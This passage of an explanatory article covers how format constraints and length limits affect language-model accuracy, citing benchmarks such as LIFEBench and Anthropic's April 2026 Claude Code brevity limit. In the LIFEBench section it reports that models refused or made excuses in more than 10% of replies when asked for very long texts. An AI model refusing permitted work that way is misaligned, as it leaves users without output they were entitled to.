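The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and enforce a format only on the answer. A grammar applied to the whole output changes both factors in the chain-of-thought formula, the probability of the reasoning and the probability of the answer given that reasoning, and it can exclude sound reasoning because of a misplaced bracket. Starting the grammar after the reasoning changes only the probability of the answer given the reasoning.

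The model can solve the problem in one call, with no mention of a format, and convert the answer in a second call. In Lee and colleagues' tests of the open models, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single call that produced a formatted answer, and worsened it in 2. For Qwen3-8B, the average accuracy loss on mathematics shrank from 8 points to 1. The second call adds time, and the method uses roughly twice as many tokens.

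Turning on the model's built-in thinking has a similar effect in one call. It improved results in 43 of the 72 comparisons, and by more on average (9.2 points compared with 6.8), but worsened them in 11. It didn't help with writing in LaTeX, whereas two calls recovered part of the lost quality.

The researchers think the remedy works because a format request usually makes the model write less. In 71% of cases the structured answer was shorter than the free-form one, and correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. The length of the hidden thinking depended mainly on the question.

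In other experiments, models also scored higher when they worked through the problem before writing the formatted answer. GPT-4o mini scored 56.7% when Fan told it to reason first and then write the JSON, compared with 37.4% when it did both at once and 59.6% without JSON. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), letting a 1-billion-parameter model write a free draft before the constrained answer raised its score on school mathematics from 15.2% to 39.0%.

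A single call can also start enforcing the grammar partway through. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, which starts the constraint. Anthropic's software works similarly, since its grammars don't apply to thinking. This approach guarantees the format only if the model finishes reasoning. As *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) notes, a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning gives no answer.

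### The same answer more often

Some requests have many good answers, and for these a format can change which one the model gives. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave each model 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", four times each. One version of each prompt asked for a single word and the other asked for the word in JSON, with nothing enforcing the format.

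With the prompt "Pick a word", the most common answer was "serendipity". Its share rose from 41% of answers in plain text to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

To measure the effect across all the prompts, Parikh used surprisal, which is −log₂ of the share of the other models' answers that match. An answer that makes up half of them scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3. The average fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, equivalent to a rise in share from 29% to 33%. The average effect was therefore fairly modest, and "serendipity" is an unusually large example of it. Only six models changed significantly when considered individually, all towards more common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed most, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits.

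The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly made that answer more common. It could also put a new answer on top. When asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 never said "cerulean" in plain text and always said it in JSON.

XML had almost the same effect as JSON. YAML and CSV had no significant effect overall, and putting answers in square brackets made them slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that training models to use tools is the main cause, since tool calls often use JSON or XML. But the request for each format had only one wording, which may also have affected the results.

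Enforcing the format again added little beyond asking for it. Across the 36 models that supported enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 when software enforced it.

Losing variety doesn't matter when the shop sorts a message into a category, because there should be only one right answer. But if the assistant returns gift ideas as JSON, customers may see the same few products more often than they would in a chat. The shop could collect the ideas in plain text and convert them in a second call, though Parikh didn't test whether that restores the variety.

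## Asking for a given length

Constrained decoding can make a reply valid JSON, but it can't make a reply end well at 200 words. Software could block the token that ends a reply until the 200th word and then allow only that token, but the text would probably stop mid-sentence. To finish properly at a given length, the model has to plan for it while it writes.

### Why a word count is hard to meet

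A model writes tokens rather than words and has no built-in counter for either, so it has to estimate the length from what it has written so far.

A reply normally ends when the software picks a special end token. If eₜ is the probability of the end token at position t, then

P(reply ends at position n) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ₋₁) × eₙ

A 200-word reply has about 267 tokens. If the chance of stopping were even 0.1% at each earlier position, 23% of replies would end too soon. In practice, the end token is likely only where the text seems complete, such as after a closing sentence. To write 200 words, the model therefore has to fit the number of points, and the detail on each, to roughly that length.

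The length requested in a prompt influences the probability that a model produces the end token, which stops the reply. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed only the requested length and recorded this probability. For Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, lower probabilities went with longer replies when the requested length was at most 2,048 words, but the pattern often reversed at much greater lengths.

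Models also seem to have a rough plan before they write the first word. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the length of a reply from the internal state of the small model Qwen2.5-7B as it produced its first token. The early layers were no use, but the predictions became much better at around the tenth layer. The improvement may partly reflect the number in the request rather than a plan for the content. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence because it changed the model's internal state instead of only reading it. Scaling certain hidden units up or down changed the length of the output without making it less informative.

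Keeping an accurate count is harder for models. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 1,000 summaries and then estimate the length of their own texts. The error grew with the length of the summary. When Zhang, Zhou and their team asked models to add a word count at the end of a reply, the reported count was usually closer to the requested length than the actual length was. GLM-4-9B reported the requested number regardless of how much it had written.

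Teaching a model to count isn't enough either. LARFT trained four models only to count the words in a text, and their ability to write to a given length hardly changed. But when LARFT then rewarded models for hitting the target length, those that had learned to count improved more than those that hadn't.

### Four controls

Developers have four ways to influence length, and they do different things:

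| Control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Length instruction in the prompt | Makes replies of the requested length more likely | The model misjudges the length |
| Token cap | Stops the output at a fixed number of tokens | The reply ends in the middle of a sentence |
| Verbosity setting | Sets a default level of detail | It is too coarse for a specific word count |
| Reasoning effort | Mainly changes how much the model thinks | The visible reply may stay just as long |

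OpenAI's interface has a verbosity setting, `text.verbosity`, which can be low, medium or high. OpenAI recommends using it to set the default length and putting any specific length in the prompt. For short answers, it also suggests listing what the model must keep, such as the conclusion and any important caveat, and what it can drop first, such as introductions and generic reassurance.

According to Anthropic, lowering the reasoning effort on Claude Opus 5 can reduce the thinking without reliably shortening the visible reply. Anthropic therefore recommends asking explicitly for brevity and, in a long system prompt, adding a short reminder near the end. Files that the model writes, such as reports, need a separate length instruction because they also tend to be longer than those of earlier models.

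A token cap that works for one model can be too low for another, even if the developer changes nothing else. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* warns that the model's tokenizer produces about 30% more tokens than its predecessor's for the same text. A reply that used to take 450 tokens would now take about 585, so a cap of 500 would cut it off. Sonnet 5 also thinks by default, unlike its predecessor, so with a tight cap and high effort, it can use almost all its tokens on thinking and be cut off soon after it starts to answer.

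### LIFEBench

LIFEBench, the benchmark by Zhang, Zhou and their team, tests how well models follow length instructions. It has 360 basic tasks, half in English and half in Chinese:

- 120 open-ended questions
- 120 creative writing tasks
- 80 reasoning problems
- 40 texts of 10,000 to 15,000 words to summarize

The benchmark tests each task at ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, with three kinds of limit: exactly, at most and at least. This makes 10,800 prompts. For Chinese, it counts characters instead of words.

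The length deviation (LD) is the difference between the actual and the requested length, as a share of the requested length:

LD = (actual length − requested length) ÷ requested length

If a developer asks for 200 words and gets 236, the deviation is 36 ÷ 200, or 18%. Averages of this number can mislead, because a reply that is 50% too long and one that is 50% too short cancel out. The researchers therefore convert each deviation into a length score (LS) between 0 and 100:

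LS = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the reply is too short

LS = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is too long

With "at most", any reply within the limit scores 100, and with "at least", any reply that reaches the minimum does. These are the scores for two replies to a request for 200 words:

| Actual length | Deviation | "Exactly 200" | "At most 200" | "At least 200" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236 words | +18% | 69.8 | 69.8 | 100 |
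| 164 words | −18% | 40.7 | 100 | 40.7 |

Replies that are too short lose more points than replies that are too long, because a user can delete extra text more easily than write what is missing. A developer whose chat window fits only 200 words might prefer to penalize long replies more.

The researchers tested 26 models from 2025 and earlier. With exact lengths, only three averaged 60 or more. These are some of the scores:

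| Model | 16 words | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 8,192 words | Average of all ten lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 58.0 | 79.1 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 67.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |

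The averages combine very different scores for shorter and longer requests. GPT-4o averaged 67 for requests of up to 1,024 words, the score a reply 20% too long would get, but only 7 for longer requests. When asked for 8,192 English words, it wrote replies that were 88% too short on average, or about 1,000 words long.

Scores were higher for the looser limits. Nineteen models averaged more than 90 with "at most", and six did with "at least". But many of these prompts are easy. A two-sentence reply satisfies "at most 8,192 words", and almost any reply satisfies "at least 16 words". At the hard end, GPT-4o scored only 1.9 when it had to write at least 8,192 words.

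Scores also varied by type of task, and summaries scored lowest for 19 of the 26 models. Most models wrote longer responses in Chinese than in English, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this lowered their scores overall.

Some long requests failed because the model declined to write the full length. When asked for 8,192 words, models gave a refusal or an excuse in more than 10% of replies on average, such as saying that the text was too long for a single response. Sometimes the model then wrote a shorter version. Technical limits don't explain most of the shortfall. In another test, the researchers asked for at least 32,768 words, or roughly the provider's claimed maximum output if that was lower. Only seven models reached the requested length even in the longest 10% of their outputs.

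Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Four base models, which hadn't had this training, averaged between 567 and 1,090 words when asked for 8,192, and sometimes refused too. The researchers suspect that the training data contains too few long texts.

### The same count in different words

Newer models still miss exact word counts, and how often they do depends heavily on how the request is phrased. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (June 2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues gave thirteen models 100 simple tasks that required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They phrased the same requirement in several ways and ran each prompt three times. A reply passed only if the whole output had exactly the right number of words.

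Here is the share of replies that passed for eleven of the models, where N stands for the number of words:

| Model | "Answer using exactly N words" (%) | "Do not use more or fewer than N words" (%) | "Avoid using any number of words other than N" (%) | "Use no word count except N" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7 | 67.0 | 43.0 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
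| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.3 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.0 | 29.7 | 38.0 | 31.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7 | 38.3 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7 | 38.3 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 36.3 | 28.7 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.3 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 26.7 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 4.7 |
| Mistral Small | 24.7 | 7.7 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Average | 49.5 | 39.0 | 28.9 | 18.7 |

(The last column comes from a separate run, in which the first phrasing averaged 49.2%.)

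The other two models, both versions of Gemini, passed less than 10% of the time with the plain request. Their saved replies averaged about three words regardless of the target length, so the researchers, who couldn't rule out a fault in their own software, left both models out of the comparison.

The wording can change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 was clearly ahead with the plain request, but with "Use no word count except N" it fell behind four other models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first.

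Positive phrasings of a length request can also differ in how well they work. In a further test with nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" worked 54.9% of the time, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which is longer and puts the number at the end, worked 36.7% of the time. Negative phrasing isn't always worse, since "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain request. The test didn't include the similar "Avoid failing to use exactly N words".

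Five people also judged whether six of the phrasings required exactly N words. They agreed at least 90% of the time for each one, including the two that worked worst with the models. So models respond differently to phrasings that people understand the same way. A developer who needs an exact count should start with the short, direct version.

These results support LIFEBench's finding that exact lengths are hard, but they don't show that models have made no progress, because the two tests measure different things. An 11-word reply to a request for 10 words fails here, while LIFEBench would give it a score of 82. With the plain request, the average error was only 0.71 words, so models usually came close.

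The models also had little chance to count before answering. The researchers capped the output at 120 tokens and turned reasoning off for GPT-5.5. In LIFEBench, o3-mini could reason first and scored 96.7 on 16-word replies. A current reasoning model might therefore do much better than the models in the table did.

Zhan and colleagues tested only very short answers, so LIFEBench's results for long texts may be out of date. Anthropic's advice for Claude Opus 5 mostly addresses replies and documents that are too long, the opposite of GPT-4o's problem, but it doesn't show how close the model would get to 8,192 words if asked for that many.

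### Words, sentences or a range

Most products don't need an exact word count, and a range is much easier for a model to meet. Zhan and colleagues also asked for answers of 8 to 12 words. Six models that took both tests succeeded 89.4% of the time with the range, compared with 47% for an exact count. DeepSeek Chat improved from 36.3% with an exact count to 92.0% with the range. The models didn't necessarily count any better, since a range of five lengths leaves more room for error.

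A developer can also ask for a number of sentences. Xiao and colleagues compared units by having models summarize government reports in 100 to 400 words or 5 to 30 sentences. Qwen3-8B came within 10 words of the target in only 6% of cases but wrote exactly the right number of sentences in 36%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 14% and 47%.

Sentence targets look easier to meet than word targets, but there are fewer sentences to count. Qwen3-8B missed the word target by 61 words on average and the sentence target by 3.8 sentences. Relative to the average target, its error was 24% for words and 22% for sentences. Llama's relative error was larger for sentences (17%) than for words (13%).

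Sentences also vary in length, so "five sentences" can mean 50 words or 150. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026), which studies how small changes to a prompt affect the output, recommends low, specific word counts such as 15, 25 or 50. It advises against asking for a number of paragraphs, or a large number of sentences, without a word count.

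Tokens are usually the wrong unit for requesting a length, because users don't see them. Llama-3.1-8B was also much worse at hitting token targets, missing them by an average of 109 tokens, compared with 33 words for word targets.

Bullet points are probably a better unit of length for models than paragraphs, at least if the developer asks for a numbered list. When the model writes "4." in front of an item, the count becomes part of the text, and the model can use it to predict what comes next. The number of items still does little to limit their length, so "three bullet points of 10 to 15 words each" is a more precise request than "three bullet points".

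### Counting while writing

Models track length poorly, so software can count it for them. Xiao and colleagues paused the model after each sentence, inserted a tag with the current length, such as `<used_tokens=120>`, and let it continue. The prompt explained what the tag meant, and the method needed no extra training.

The average error in the length of Qwen3-8B's summaries fell from 61 words to 21, and the share within 10 words of the target rose from 6% to 48%. The share with exactly the right number of sentences rose from 36% to 79%. Another model rated their quality almost the same as before.

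The tags worked less well for general questions. Qwen3-8B's average error still fell from 46 words to 21, but its quality score dropped from 8.06 to 7.50 because the model sometimes wrote to reach the target rather than to answer the question. Training the model on replies that contained the tags reduced the error further, to 14 words, and brought the quality score back to 8.07.

The paper describes the improvement without training as consistent, but its results include exceptions. With token targets, the smaller Qwen3-4B hit the target more often, yet its average error grew from 58 to 61 tokens on summaries and from 80 to 93 on short biographies, so some of its replies must have missed by much more than before.

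Developers who use a model through an API often can't pause it after each sentence, but their code can count the words in a finished draft and send it back if it is too long. For the shop's 30-word limit, the second request could be "This reply has 38 words. Cut it to 30 or fewer and keep both prices." The model then has an exact count and a text to trim, but the customer has to wait for another call. The code should check the new version too.

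Reasoning models sometimes do this themselves. Zhang and colleagues read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and saw it write a draft, count the words and revise. This helped somewhat with short texts but failed with long ones. Reasoning wasn't a reliable advantage. LIFEBench has six pairs of a standard model and a related reasoning model. The reasoning model scored higher for exact lengths in four of them, once by only 0.2 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7, well below DeepSeek-V3's 54.3.

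### Planning long texts

For long texts, an outline can help more than counting. When Zhang and colleagues gave four models a detailed outline for creative texts of 8,192 words, the scores were far higher:

| Model | Without outline | With outline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1 | 76.4 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 12.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 66.6 |

The comparison isn't quite fair. The scores without an outline match the models' averages for all four types of task, while the new test used only creative writing, where many models did best. The researchers also wrote the original outlines by hand, so people did part of the planning. Still, the differences are too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

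An outline probably works because it replaces one long target with several shorter ones. GPT-4o was reasonably accurate up to about 1,000 words, so a developer who needs 8,000 could ask for ten sections of 800 words, each in its own call. If some sections are too long and others too short, the errors partly cancel out. The developer would have to check that the sections don't repeat each other.

### Training for length

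Companies that train models can also reward them for meeting a target. *LARFT* uses this reward, where L is the actual length and c the requested one:

reward = 1 − |L − c| ÷ c, but never less than 0

If a prompt requests 200 words, a reply of 236 words scores 0.82, as does a reply of 164 words. The same training also has the model count the words in its own replies. This counting task is weighted most heavily early on, then gradually phased out.

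The researchers, several of whom also created LIFEBench, compared this with ordinary training on the reward alone and with two older methods that put length information into the training examples. PositionID adds word counts to the training texts, and Ruler uses special tokens that stand for ranges of length. These are the LIFEBench scores for targets under 4,000 words:

| Model | Before training | PositionID | Ruler | Reward only | LARFT |
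|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 34.0 | 33.5 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Both methods that train on length-tagged examples made the models worse. The researchers suggest this happened because long texts dominated the training and the models never saw examples of a wrong length. The same method can work under other conditions. When Xiao and colleagues used Ruler to train Qwen3-8B to write answers of 100 to 400 words, the average error fell from 46 words to 21, but the quality score also fell, from 8.06 to 6.70.

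LARFT can also reduce a model's general ability. The paper reports a drop of at most 2.02 points on three tests of general ability, but its own results show that Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5% to 74.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other three models lost at most 2.4 points on that test or improved slightly. Training on the reward alone hurt Llama-3.1-8B just as much, so the counting practice probably didn't cause the drop.

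## What length limits cost in accuracy and content

A length limit can make a model's answer worse even when the model meets it. Limiting the model's written reasoning may lead to a wrong answer, while limiting the reply may make the model leave out an explanation, a warning or a correction, even if the answer is right.

### The Claude Code limit of April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reads and edits files by calling tools and writes comments for the user between calls. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic noticed that the model wrote much more than its predecessor, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one attempt to shorten its output. On 16 April 2026, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses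 to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out on 20 April.

The length limit can't have caused all the complaints, because they began in early March, before it was added. Two other faults had also affected users, and both ended before the limit was introduced. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier thinking in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.

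The ablation is better evidence against the line than the complaints are, but it isn't conclusive. Anthropic says the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might be harmless in another prompt. The company doesn't name the evaluation or say whether 3% means percentage points, and a drop that small is hard to detect without a large test. It also doesn't report separate results for the two limits. The limit on text between tool calls seems the more likely cause because it had no exception for tasks that need more detail, but that is a guess.

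If the evaluation checked whether the finished code worked, the drop suggests that the limit cut text the model was using to solve the task. With only 25 words, for example, the model may not write out why a test failed before it chooses the next edit. Such an evaluation doesn't measure what users understood, so it can't show whether they lacked explanations they needed.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user who found that the prompt still contained brevity instructions after 20 April. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five problems at once, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the length limit alone.

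A developer can test separately for lost accuracy and lost content. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and outputs, checks whether a shortened reply has the right answer and whether it means the same as the model's unrestricted reply. A reply that passes the first check but fails the second may have lost something the reader needed or only a pleasantry, so someone still has to look at what is missing.

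### Shorter reasoning

Researchers have studied how length limits harm accuracy mostly by asking models to shorten their chain of thought. *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving* (Renze and Guven, 2024) reports that asking for concise reasoning shortened replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 48.7% on average, with almost no loss of accuracy overall. But on mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's performance fell by 27.69%.

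A year later, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, asked models to use at most five words for each reasoning step. For a problem in which Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left, the model might write only "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". Nothing enforced the limit, but the prompt included examples written in this style. The researchers compared these drafts with ordinary step-by-step reasoning:

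| Task and model | Full steps (% correct) | Drafts (% correct) | Full steps (tokens) | Drafts (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, GPT-4o | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52 | 17 |
| Coin flips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 135 | 19 |
| Sports questions, GPT-4o | 95.9 | 98.3 | 29 | 15 |
| Sports questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2 | 97.3 | 189 | 14 |
| Dates, GPT-4o | 90.2 | 88.1 | 76 | 30 |
| Dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0 | 89.7 | 173 | 31 |
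| School mathematics, GPT-4o | 95.4 | 91.1 | 205 | 44 |
| School mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8 | 91.4 | 190 | 40 |
| School mathematics without examples, GPT-4o | 94.8 | 84.4 | 278 | 76 |
| School mathematics without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 65.5 | 249 | 74 |

The drafts saved tokens without reducing accuracy on coin flips and sports questions, but accuracy fell by about 4 points in school mathematics. The figure in the paper's abstract, that drafts use as little as 7.6% of the tokens, comes from Claude's results on the sports questions.

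Without the examples in the prompt, Claude's drafts were only 3.6 points more accurate than answers with no reasoning. The researchers suspect that models have seen few such drafts in training. Small models lost more accuracy even with examples. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, fell from 70.7% to 52.5% on school mathematics.

Length limits saved fewer tokens in programming. *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (Yang, 2025) tested five-word reasoning steps with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 300 real software problems. The model still needed 55.4% of the tokens used with standard chain-of-thought prompting, and it kept over 90% of its quality on measures such as correctness and maintainability. That result could still include a loss of several percent, and Anthropic removed its length limit over a drop of 3%.

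A developer can also put a token budget in the prompt. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, had the model estimate how many tokens a question needs, then asked it to reason step by step in fewer tokens than that. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Test | No budget (% correct) | Budget (% correct) | No budget (tokens) | Budget (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
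| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.4 | 84.5 | 318 | 77 |
| GSM8K-Zero (the question contains the answer) | 99.5 | 98.7 | 253 | 23 |
| MathBench, arithmetic | 75.0 | 73.7 | 314 | 40 |
| MathBench, middle school | 84.7 | 79.3 | 554 | 238 |
| MathBench, high school | 84.0 | 80.0 | 653 | 255 |
| MathBench, college | 78.0 | 70.0 | 676 | 260 |
| Average | 83.8 | 81.0 | 461 | 149 |

On average, the budget cut the output by about two thirds and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. Accuracy fell little or not at all on the easy tests, but it fell by 8 points on college mathematics. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini lost less than 1 point on the college problems while using 42% fewer tokens.

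A token budget that is too small can produce longer output than a larger one. In one example, GPT-4o mini used 258 tokens without a budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. The researchers think the model stops following a limit it can't meet and goes back to longer reasoning.

### Why hard questions lose more

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They tested 31 prompts, including "be concise", limits on words or steps, and instructions to use only numbers or ignore grammar. For most questions, they found a minimum number of tokens below which the model usually failed and above which it usually succeeded. If t is the length of the reasoning and τᵢ is the minimum for question i, then

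answer i is correct if t ≥ τᵢ, and wrong otherwise.

Suppose eight of ten questions need 60 tokens of reasoning each and the other two need 300. Cutting the reasoning from 400 tokens to 100 then loses two correct answers, while cutting it from 200 to 100 loses none, because the two harder questions already fail at 200. Reasoning on easy questions can shrink a lot before accuracy falls, because those questions need few tokens.

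The rule correctly predicted about 90% or more of the results for each model and test. Some of that success is automatic, because the researchers chose each question's minimum to fit the same results. But Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the budget for a sample of school mathematics problems. For 91% of them, every budget above a certain size led to a right answer and every smaller one led to a wrong answer.

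The style of the reasoning mattered less than its length. On a set of university-level mathematics questions, GPT-4o got 81% right with 586 tokens of ordinary reasoning, 80% with 415 tokens when asked to be concise, and 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. With no reasoning, it got 42%. The instruction to ignore grammar reduced accuracy more for Llama 3.3 70B, from 74% to 68%.

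Whether extra tokens help depends partly on their content. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) compared shorter and longer answers that followed the same plan. Among the 25 models tested, the extra tokens made almost no difference for independently trained reasoning models. Where they did help other models, the gain came with text that checked the work. A length limit is therefore most likely to do harm if it removes calculations or checks, and a prompt that only asks for fewer words doesn't specify what to cut.

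Reasoning models often write more than they need to. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a model trained to think more briefly than Qwen3.5-9B, using an average of 8,229 thinking tokens instead of 12,643. Most of the tokens it cut were ones the original model produced after the answer was already settled. But when both models could think for up to 80,000 tokens, the concise one solved 25 fewer problems on a hard set and 15 fewer in competition mathematics. Some of the original model's very long attempts eventually reached the right answer.

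Prompting a model to be brief is less reliable than training it to be brief. In *SEER* (2025), a prompt for concise reasoning shortened most reasoning models' thinking, but usually only a little, and the effect varied between models and tests. Accuracy sometimes stayed the same or improved.

### When brevity helps

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several attempts at the same question and found that the shortest was more likely to be correct than one picked at random. This doesn't show that a length limit would have improved the longer attempts, since they may have been long because the model had made a mistake and couldn't resolve it.

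In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that large models did worse than small ones on 115 of 1,485 test problems. When Hakim asked for brief answers, such as fewer than 50 words for mathematics, the accuracy of four larger models on these problems rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the accuracy of three small models fell by 3.1 percentage points.

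Hakim's choice of problems makes this result less impressive, because the large models had already done badly on them. Almost any change to the prompt could correct some of those wrong answers, and there were few right answers it could make wrong. Hakim also chose large models partly because they tended to overthink, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. On the reading test, where the model has to combine facts from a passage, brevity didn't narrow the gap at all.

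Limiting the length of replies can also stop a model from correcting its mistakes. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when its response was capped at 96 tokens and 43.2% when the cap was 1,024. The higher cap also led it to abandon more of its right answers, 13.6% instead of 8.4%.

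If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

With the longer limit, accuracy rose by 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). With the shorter one, it fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Both limits were token caps, and the shorter one cut off many responses. A model told to be brief might use the space better.

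### Brevity and factual accuracy

A reply can be too short to correct a false assumption in the question. Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, measured this in its *Phare* benchmark by asking 17 models questions based on satirical articles and other false stories in English, French and Spanish (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025). One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No such plan existed, but one model named Italy and invented a secret agreement.

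The system prompt was either neutral or asked for a short answer, such as "in a few words". Each model gave about 440 answers with each type of prompt. Three of the 17 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged all the answers, including their own, by majority vote. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, significantly worse at resisting the false stories, by up to 20%. The difference wasn't statistically significant for the other six, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

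*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) attributes this to the length of a good rebuttal. The model has to point out the false assumption, explain the error and give the correct information, while going along with the assumption takes only a few words. But the judges also accepted a reply that the model knew of no such event, which easily fits in one sentence. The limit therefore made the models less likely to give a safe answer, even though they still had room for one.

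It is unclear how much accuracy newer models lose when asked to be brief. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) describes Giskard's next round of tests, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but no better at handling leading questions or subtle false assumptions. But the published results don't compare concise and neutral prompts, so they show only that the underlying weakness remained.

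*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that when models could choose the length of their answers, invented answers tended to be longer than correct ones. Longer answers also contain more claims that could be wrong, which makes them hard to compare with shorter ones. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) asked for concise, neutral or detailed answers to 50 questions about supplied texts. The concise answers scored higher for sticking to the text, but the detailed ones scored higher after a correction for length. A developer who counts only false statements may therefore reward a model for leaving things out.

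Length also affects whether readers notice a mistake. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers were correct. When an answer was wrong, their estimated chance of judging it correctly was 54% if it was medium-length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Short answers may give readers too little to check, and long ones may make the mistake harder to find.

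### Saying what the reply must keep

A word limit alone doesn't specify which content matters. OpenAI's advice addresses this problem by having the prompt list what a short answer must keep and what it can drop first. In OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-5.6, the content to keep is the conclusion, the supporting evidence, any important caveat and the next action. OpenAI doesn't publish a test of this wording.

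The computer shop's question about the BlueWave Chromebook shows the difference. The customer asks how much more it costs than the TechPro Desktop, although it is the cheaper of the two. Suppose the prompt says only "Keep the response to the customer to 30 words or fewer." The model might reply:

```
The price difference between the BlueWave Chromebook and the
TechPro Desktop is $750. Let me know if you have any other
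questions!
```

This invented reply has 22 words, and the number is right. But it leaves out the correction, so the customer will probably go on believing that the Chromebook costs $750 more. The developer could write this instead:

```
Keep the response to the customer to about 30 words.

Always include:
- a correction of any false assumption about our products
- the answer to the question, with any prices it depends on

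Cut greetings, repetition and offers of further help first.
If the required content does not fit, use more words.
This limit applies only to the response, not to your reasoning.
```

A good reply would now be:

```
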